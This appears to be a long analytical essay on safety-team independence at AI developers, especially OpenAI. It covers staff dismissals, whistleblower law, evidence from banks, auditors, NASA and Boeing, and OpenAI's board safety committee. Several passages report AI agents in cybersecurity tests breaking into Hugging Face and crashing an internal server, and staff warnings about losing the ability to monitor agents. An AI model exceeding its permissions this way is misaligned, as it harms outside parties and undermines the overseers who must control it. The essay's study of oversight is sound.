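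Press reports disagree about his job. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls him a "Safety Transparency Lead". Bloomberg's report, carried as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), says he "previously led transparency work" on the safety team. The Russian newspaper Kommersant called him the head of OpenAI's safety department, which is almost certainly wrong, since Johannes Heidecke and then Saachi Jain led safety systems that year. His exact title is unconfirmed, but his own description of the job, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, fits a senior specialist in what OpenAI told the public about safety rather than the head of its safety organisation.

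Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of culture, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast. Resigning made his criticism more credible because he gave up a valuable job to make it. However, an employee can resign only once, and Robinson will not be there to object if whoever writes the next safety report leaves something out.

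### How fear changes what a team reports

A company can discourage dissent without dismissing anyone for it, so long as employees believe that it might. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an employee suspects that a model is dangerous and thinks the chance that she is right is *q*. If she is right, her warning would do an amount of good *B*. Speaking up also carries a chance *p* of losing her job, which would cost her *L*. She speaks up only if

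*q* × *B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose *B* is 10 and *L* is 100, because she would lose her salary, future shares and place in the research. If she thinks the chance of dismissal is 1%, she will report any danger she considers more than 10% likely. If news of a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate to 5%, she will report only dangers she considers more than 50% likely. If her estimate reaches 10%, she will report nothing, even if she is certain of the danger.

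Employees who fear for their jobs stop reporting early doubts first. This is bad for safety, because the first sign of a serious fault is often a strange result that probably has a harmless explanation. A frightened team might still report a model that obviously helps people build weapons, but would be less likely to mention that a model's reasoning had recently become harder to follow. If employees stopped reporting anything, the company could truthfully say that it had never dismissed anyone for raising a concern.

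Employees also speak up less if they expect executives to ignore them. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If colleagues concluded that a warning would do half as much good as before, *B* would fall to 5, and the employee who faced a 1% chance of dismissal would need to be 20% sure before she spoke up.

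A team's clearance is less informative to outsiders when its members are afraid to object. If the independent team in the earlier invented example withheld half its objections out of fear, its clearance would raise an outsider's confidence to only 93.6%, instead of 97.7%.

Wang feared that employees would now be too afraid to tell outside auditors "what's really going on". She had a personal interest in saying so, but her reasoning is sound. The remaining staff do not know which conversations led to the dismissals, so the cautious response is to avoid any conversation that might get them dismissed too. A clear rule, even a strict one, would frighten them less because they could speak freely about everything it allowed. The three researchers' request for written rules on outside contacts is therefore useful even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

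These effects are only predictions, and the calculation leaves out courage, friendship and professional pride. OpenAI could test these predictions by publishing the number of concerns its staff raised each month before and after October 2026.

### What California's SB 53 protects

In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, they asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and for freedom from retaliation if they went public. California later met part of this request with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes protections for whistleblowers.

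SB 53's main protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most safety researchers, but probably not a salesperson or product engineer who noticed such a risk. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a manager.

California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for example by failing to follow its own published safety framework. A catastrophic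 risk broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. This allows a safety researcher to reach the board without going through the chief executive. But the directors might not hear of a danger for up to three months, and the company may have released the model by then. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only four people understand how to monitor a new design, a detailed complaint about it will not stay anonymous for long.

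In October's case, the three researchers probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, assuming they worked in California, but their protection would depend on why OpenAI dismissed them. If it dismissed Korbak because of how he spoke to METR, the law would probably not protect him, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The same goes for messages to Greenblatt. If, as Korbak believes, OpenAI dismissed him for warning his managers that they were losing the ability to monitor AI agents, SB 53 might protect him. He would still have to show that he had pointed to a specific and substantial danger, and a court might consider a general worry about future designs too vague.

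SB 53 would give him an advantage in court. An employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. To do that, OpenAI would have to show a judge the evidence it has withheld from the public. It is not confirmed whether any of the three has brought a claim.

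### Europe's channel and the federal bill

The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the Act anonymously. The Act also extends the EU's general protections against retaliation to people who report such breaches, and this was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

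Balesni, Korbak and Wang could probably have used the channel to report a breach by OpenAI, which offers its models in Europe. The AI Office might then have asked questions. Reporting would have been much less likely to save their jobs, because the rules against retaliation work through the national laws of EU countries, and an American court would not ordinarily apply those laws to a dismissal in San Francisco. Private conversations with METR would not count as reports to an authority there either.

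In the United States, Grassley and several other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal authorities, Congress or their own managers about AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or serious dangers to the public. Workers who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to remove these rights. Neither chamber is confirmed to have passed the bill. The House Democrats asked Altman for a promise, which suggests that they did not think federal law already gave them what they wanted.

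| Protection | Status | Protected ways to report | Would it have applied in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate, anonymous internal channel | Possibly, for warnings to managers; probably not for talks with METR or Redwood |
| EU channel and whistleblower rules | Channel open since November 2025; protection due from August 2026 | The AI Office, other authorities, internal channels; the public in limited cases | The channel was probably available, but protection against dismissal in the US is unlikely |
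| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025; passage not confirmed | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | No, unless it had become law; even then, probably not for talks with METR or Redwood |

All three protect an employee who goes to a government or a manager, but not one who speaks too frankly to an outside evaluator whom the company has invited in. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators, including METR, so more of its employees will face this problem. Legislators could close the gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of people whom employees may tell, and requiring the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. OpenAI could do much the same by contract, without a new law.

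## Does the reporting line change outcomes in other industries?

There are too few AI developers, and they reorganise too often, to measure the effect of their reporting lines. Banks, auditors, NASA and Boeing have longer records. The best statistics come from banking, where researchers could compare how dozens of companies fared in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks with high-ranking, well-paid risk managers and an active board committee appear to suffer smaller losses. There is much less evidence on the reporting line alone, and an experiment with internal auditors points in the opposite direction to the banking results.

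### Thirteen banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like that of an AI company's head of safety. The officer estimates how much the bank could lose, while colleagues earn bonuses for making loans and trades that might go wrong. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid asked whether banks did better in the crisis if this officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

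The study started with 372 US banks and used data from 2006, the last full year before the crisis. Smaller banks disclosed little about reporting lines, so this part of the study covers only 85 banks, most of them large. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had some other arrangement or no chief risk officer.

The main outcome was the return to shareholders from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged -26% across the 85 banks. Aebi and colleagues estimated the effect of each reporting line while holding constant other measurable factors, such as a bank's size, capital and share of assets in loans. The ranges in the table follow from their published test statistics.

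| Chief risk officer reports to | Banks | Difference in return from the other 72 banks | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 7 to 41 higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower | 0 to 55 lower |

On these estimates, $100 invested in an otherwise average bank in July 2007 would have shrunk to about $98 if the officer reported to the board, $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive, and $74 in the remaining banks. The size of these differences is a reason to doubt that the reporting line caused all of them.

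The biggest problem is the small number of banks. If one of the six banks in the chief executive's group had returned 60 percentage points more, the group's average would have risen by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues got similar results when they measured profits instead of share prices, lengthened the crisis period and accounted for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis. But these checks all use the same 13 banks or fewer, so they can't do much about the small sample.

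Cautious directors could also explain the result. They might have their risk officer report to them and also stop the bank from making reckless loans, so the reporting line would be a sign of their caution. The reporting lines were in place in 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them, but that doesn't rule out a common cause. Economists often deal with this problem by finding an "instrument", something that changes the reporting line but has no other effect on the bank's losses. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid one. A randomised experiment would be better still. Researchers have run one on who pays pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but nobody is known to have assigned banks' reporting lines at random.

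Some of the study's other results cast doubt on whether reporting to the board is better. Banks with more independent directors, or with directors who had more experience in finance, did no better in the crisis and, in some calculations, did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. So a risk officer gains little by reporting to the board if the directors are as keen on growth as the chief executive. The same applies to a safety team at an AI company whose directors want the next model released as soon as possible.

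Having a risk committee was not enough either. In the study's main calculation, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 percentage points lower, and each meeting it held in a year with returns about 5 points higher. By that estimate, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be associated with higher returns than having no committee, but the average committee met about four times.

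### Rank, pay and a bank's worst days

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power risk managers had, of which the reporting line is only one part. They studied 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they combined six facts into an index:

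- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. When a company's index was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between companies, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower. That is equivalent to an average fall of about 4.4% on those days instead of the overall average of 4.7%. When they compared each company with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%, equivalent to a fall of about 4.1%. Companies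 that had scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

These effects are modest, and easier to believe than a gap of 52 percentage points between two kinds of bank. But they depend on adjusting correctly for company size. Without that adjustment, the index and tail risk were almost unrelated, because the largest companies tended to have both strong risk managers and risky businesses. Companies with strong risk managers also seemed to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but this effect disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli improved the size adjustment to account for the disproportionate holdings of the very largest companies.

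Ellul and Yerramilli did more than Aebi and colleagues to establish a cause. Comparing a company with itself over time removes any lasting difference in culture, but not a change in its appetite for risk. A new chief executive, for example, might sell risky assets and promote the risk manager in the same year. To deal with this, they used as an instrument how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. A company might copy its peers, and what its peers did in 1999 should have no direct effect on its own losses in 2008. The results held up, but the method isn't conclusive, because companies of similar size deal with similar regulators and markets, which could affect both their risk management and their later losses. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in a company's appetite for risk cannot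 explain the whole effect.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main index leaves out the reporting line. They got similar results when they added a version of it to an alternative index, but that version recorded whether a committee of managers reported to the board, not who the chief risk officer reported to. The study is therefore good evidence that a strong risk function helps, but almost no evidence about the reporting line by itself. They also tried to separate the effect of the officer's relative pay from that of the quality of the board's oversight. When they compared each company with itself over time, neither had a clear effect alone.

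The index only loosely predicted which companies would get into serious trouble. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score before the crisis, and its bank failed in 2009. Wachovia scored above average, yet heavy mortgage losses forced it to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. Wells Fargo had the highest score of all, but regulators fined it in 2016 because its staff had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission, misconduct that has little to do with credit losses. Similarly, an AI company's safety team could be good at assessing the risk from biological weapons and miss what the company's own agents were doing on its network.

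Appointing chief risk officers didn't protect the industry, even though the share of the companies that had one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008. After the 1998 crisis, the companies that suffered most did not strengthen their risk management any more than the others did.

### Two bosses by law

US law requires the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), which date from 2014, set this rule for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has the same requirement for companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion. At large foreign banks, the US chief risk officer reports to a US risk committee and to the bank's global chief risk officer, according to the eCFR, the online edition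 of the federal rules.

An officer who reports to both the chief executive and the committee can take part in daily decisions and still answer to people who don't make them. Officers must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, so an officer who kept these quiet at the chief executive's request would be breaking the rule.

The rule also includes requirements relevant to most of the five tests of independence. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The officer oversees the bank's risk limits and the testing of its controls, and this work requires wide access to information. The committee must have no other duties, meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. Its chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years or belong to the immediate family of a recent executive.

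But the rule does not require the chief executive to get the committee's consent before dismissing the officer, and it does not give the officer an explicit right to veto a transaction. A company could close the first gap by giving the committee a vote on the officer's appointment and removal.

It is hard to tell whether the rule has worked, because it took effect for all large US banks at about the same time, leaving no similar group for comparison. It hasn't prevented every failure. According to a 2023 document in the Federal Register, reviews of that year's bank failures named poor governance and risk management as contributing factors. Silicon Valley Bank, one of those that failed, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, so during that time nobody was in the post to use the reporting line.

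### Internal auditors who feared the board

The usual argument for reporting to the board is that an employee will be franker with directors than with the managers whose work is in question. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this in an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. The researchers varied how strong the signs of fraud were and whether the auditor would report to management or to the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts.

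The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the audit committee than to management, and they gave the committee lower risk assessments. If they had simply been afraid of offending managers, one would expect the opposite.

One explanation is that auditors had come to fear the audit committee more than management. *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, in the edition sold by the Institute of Internal Auditors, argues that audit committees' added power may itself threaten auditors' independence. An auditor who raises a false alarm could lose the confidence of the directors, who now decide the auditor's future. This is plausible, but at least two other explanations fit the result.

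The auditors might still have been afraid of managers. A high assessment sent to managers lets them fix the problem quietly, but one sent to the directors embarrasses managers who may still control the auditor's office, daily work and next promotion. If so, the auditors were only partly independent, and the solution would be to remove the managers' remaining power over them.

Or the auditors might have thought that a warning to directors needs better evidence. People often tell a colleague about a suspicion they would not put in a formal report. An auditor with that standard might give the committee a lower figure without fearing anyone, but the directors would still hear less than the managers.

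A further experiment could separate these explanations by changing who decides the auditor's pay and dismissal, but not whom the auditor reports to. If auditors fear the committee, giving it more control over their jobs should lower their assessments further. If they fear managers, the same change should raise them. If they are only holding the formal report to a higher standard, the change should make little difference.

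Unlike the bank studies, this was an experiment, so the auditors' bosses can't have chosen the reporting line for reasons that also affected the answers. But nobody's job was at stake, and auditors who imagine reporting to a committee might behave differently after working with its members for five years. The experiment also set who the auditors reported to, but not how threatened they felt, so the evidence that fear lowered their assessments is weaker than the evidence that the reporting line did.

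Anyone proposing that AI developers have an internal audit function that reports to the board has to account for this result. A safety researcher might mention an early doubt to her manager over coffee but leave it out of a paper for the directors because she can't prove that anything is wrong. Directors could reduce the problem by asking for doubtful cases and not holding false alarms against the people who raise them.

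An internal auditor's next job may influence their work as much as their current boss does. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) describes companies that hire or transfer people into internal audit for a fairly short time to train them for management. These auditors might hesitate to offend a department they hope to join, no matter whom they report to. Exchanging staff between safety and research at an AI company carries the same risk.

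### NASA and the loss of *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but had not independently raised questions or challenges.

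The investigators attributed part of this silence to the shuttle safety staff's dependence on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, which weakened their position as independent advisers. A programme manager who is short of money can hardly avoid asking how much safety work is necessary, and the safety staff know that their funding depends on that manager.

NASA had already tried to fix this after the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. A presidential commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, the agency's equivalent of a chief executive, and NASA created one. But in 2003 the investigators found that the office mostly set policy and gave advice, while the people who did the safety work on the shuttle still relied on the programme. The safety head's direct access to the administrator did little for the staff who saw the evidence.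 An AI company could make the same mistake by promoting its head of safety while leaving the testers' computing budget with the product division.

The investigators recommended that the headquarters safety office have direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff and its own budget. They also recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It alone would grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. These recommendations covered budget, access and stop authority as well as the reporting line.

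NASA adopted much of this. In 2003 it opened an engineering and safety centre whose staff could investigate problems independently of the programmes. In 2005 it made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, but it soon changed to a system in which engineers, safety specialists and medical staff hold "technical authority" and are funded separately from the programmes they oversee. If they disagree with a programme manager, they can take the dispute up their own chain of command, as far as the administrator.

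In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, declined to approve the next launch of the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might come off the fuel tank again and destroy the vehicle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

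This is a rare public example of a safety team being credible under a chief executive who has the last word. O'Connor and Scolese couldn't stop the launch, but the public learned of their objections beforehand, and both kept their jobs. When they approved a later flight, outsiders had reason to think their approval was sincere.

It is harder to say whether the reforms made the shuttle safer. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. Before those missions, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. NASA also inspected the shuttle's heat shield in orbit after 2003 and redesigned parts of the tank, so the new organisation deserves only some of the credit for any improvement.

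### Boeing's new reporting lines

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software had pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. In August 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Until then, the company's engineers had mostly reported to the heads of its business units. The next month, Boeing announced that they would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. A new safety organisation would report jointly to the chief engineer and the board committee. On paper, the safety organisation's dual reporting line resembles the one that US banking rules require.

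On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, then put it back without the bolts. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal.

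Boeing had designed the new reporting lines mainly to help engineers raise concerns about aircraft design and testing. The accident came from a fault in factory work, so it doesn't prove that the reporting lines failed. It does show that a board committee can do little about something nobody writes down. Nobody reading a summary in head office would have seen a problem, because the removal of the part was never recorded.

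Seven weeks later, an expert panel published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had convened the panel on the orders of Congress, and its work had begun before the accident. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and it found that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. It also found that Boeing's safety procedures were complicated and kept changing, which confused the staff who had to follow them.

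The panel's most useful finding for AI developers concerns Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had changed their reporting line, and the panel found that this left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first.

### What carries over to AI developers

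These industries have regular measures of failure, and most have a regulator that can refuse permission to operate. AI developers have less of both.

| | Banks | NASA's shuttle | Boeing | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular measure of failure | Loan losses and daily share prices | Faults recorded on each flight | Accident and incident reports | No shared measure |
| Outside permission | Banking licence | None needed for its own launches | FAA certificates | No general licence in the United States |
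| Outside inspection | Government examiners | Advisory panels, and investigators after accidents | FAA inspectors | Mostly evaluators whom the company invites |

Without a shared measure, it is very hard to learn from experience which reporting line works. Suppose that one release in 50 led to a serious accident at companies with a weak safety team, and one in 100 at companies with a strong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 2,300 releases from each group, which would include some 70 serious accidents in total. Banking researchers avoided this problem by studying ordinary bad days as well as collapses. AI researchers could similarly measure how often AI agents exceed their permissions, how long staff take to notice, and how often outside testers find a danger that the safety team missed. Companies would have to report these figures in the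 same way, and an honest company with good monitoring might look worse at first because it would find more problems.

Outside inspectors can give an internal safety team more influence. A bank's chief risk officer can point out that government examiners will ask about a risky trade. After the door plug accident, the FAA grounded similar aircraft and limited how fast Boeing could build the 737 MAX. Executives who expect this kind of response have a reason to listen to their own safety staff. An AI safety team with the same reporting line may therefore have less influence than a bank's risk managers, because executives have less to fear from ignoring it. But the team's independence matters more to the public when nobody else is checking the company.

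NASA is the closest parallel to an AI company because it decided for itself whether the shuttle was ready to fly and wanted to keep to its schedule. But NASA had to answer to Congress, and the investigators of both shuttle accidents published detailed accounts of what they found inside the agency. NASA's lesson about money applies almost unchanged to an AI developer, which could give its safety team a budget for staff and computing power that research and product managers cannot cut, whether or not the team reported to the chief executive.

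The older industries' timetables carry over less well. A quarterly committee meeting may be enough for a bank's loans, and NASA usually had weeks or months between shuttle flights to debate the risk from foam debris. But AI agents broke into Hugging Face over about three days. In a case like that, a right to reach the directors would be useful only if the head of safety could call them the same evening and someone had the authority to stop the work before they answered.

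## Can a board committee or internal audit make the team independent?

A safety team that can appeal to the board of directors does not have to accept its managers' decision as final. But the appeal is of little use if the directors know only what the chief executive tells them, or if they would lose their seats by siding with the team. OpenAI has faced both problems. Its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and reinstated him within a week, and the company has had a board safety committee since 2024.

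### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (the chief executive). The other five members were employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and safety systems, so six of the nine original members were Altman or people who worked under him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Fortune noted that Leike's criticism of the company could bring scrutiny of Altman's role on the committee.

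OpenAI changed the committee after that review and described the result in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman left, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Along with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief it on the test results for major models, so the directors would hear about a new model mainly from the executives who wanted to release it, though they would also have regular contact with safety staff.

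In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On these matters, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

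The approval right goes further than version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI wrote before the restructuring. A release should now mean that the directors were satisfied with the evidence they saw, but the safety team may not have been satisfied.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). How far those powers extend is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The company also hasn't explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". OpenAI might include training a model to reason in a way people can't read, or it might treat that as ordinary research.

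Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

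Someone who writes this when he joins is unlikely to approve a release just to please the chief executive. His appointment also gives outsiders a new source of evidence, because they would notice if he resigned.

Christiano has no vote on the company's board, which helps OpenAI meet another of the attorneys general's conditions. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano seems to be the second. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current" director besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. California is not known to have raised this.

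### What the committee has delayed

In October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the campaigner Robert Weissman as calling the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI the following May. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that management had not resisted.

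This is better evidence than a press release because Kolter was under oath and delays are costly. But outsiders don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or how many releases the committee had reviewed. The number of reviews matters a great deal. In the earlier invented example, an independent team objected to 125 of every 1,000 models and a captured team to 19. If an outsider starts out thinking the committee is equally likely to behave like either team, two delays in 20 reviews would raise the chance that it behaves like the independent one from 50% to about 85%, while two in 50 would lower it to about 15%.

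The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or its requests may have delayed them by only a few days.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. If the contract works as California's terms describe, the committee must have approved the release or at least chosen not to stop it. There is no confirmation of whether the committee voted, what it saw or whether it set conditions, and no known case of it refusing a release outright. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), but the committee's part in that decision is also unclear.

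Even less is known about what the committee did before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's security responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The committee could have halted them, because its authority covers the development of models as well as their release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about these events. After the break-in, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

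Part-time directors can't watch daily tests themselves, so they need staff who can. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Yet California's terms require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, its board decides. So if the committee has no analysts of its own, that may be partly because the directors haven't insisted on having them.

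### The dismissal of November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had complete legal authority over the chief executive in 2023. On 17 November, four of the six used it to dismiss Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". One of the four, Sutskever, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified that he spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

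The directors could not control where employees chose to work. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, so the staff could threaten to leave with little risk to themselves. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a company with almost no employees. Altman returned after five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and only D'Angelo, who now sits on the safety committee, remained.

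The board's poor preparation might explain its defeat just as well as Altman's power does. The directors gave the public and the staff very little explanation. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the directors made interim chief executive. She said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed them for a fuller justification. A board with a detailed case, a willing successor and support among senior staff might have succeeded.

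The dispute also wasn't mainly about a particular dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. In March 2024, the company said the firm had found that the directors acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

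These events suggest that a safety committee's smaller powers, such as delaying a launch, may be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive. Few employees would resign over a three-week delay, so executives have reason to take a threat to delay seriously. A threat of dismissal is less convincing because the last attempt failed. But if executives ignored an order to delay, the directors would have to choose between a lawsuit, a public complaint and another dismissal.

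### What the directors did not know

Several former directors have said the board lacked basic information. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the company's failure to communicate with it about the release. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of the launch on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI staff saw ChatGPT as a modest preview of technology that developers could already use. That may explain why nobody told the board, but it also means the directors depended on staff to judge which launches were important.

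Murati's testimony concerned a check below the board of directors. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed releases. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. If she is right, a chief executive could get round the company's reviewers by claiming that someone else had given permission. The check would have worked only because she found out, from the lawyers or some other way, that the claim was false.

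These witnesses have interests of their own. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati founded a competitor to OpenAI. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, which makes it less likely that she invented the story to damage him. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* explained, so it did not settle who was right about Altman's honesty.

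### Why a stricter board may hear less

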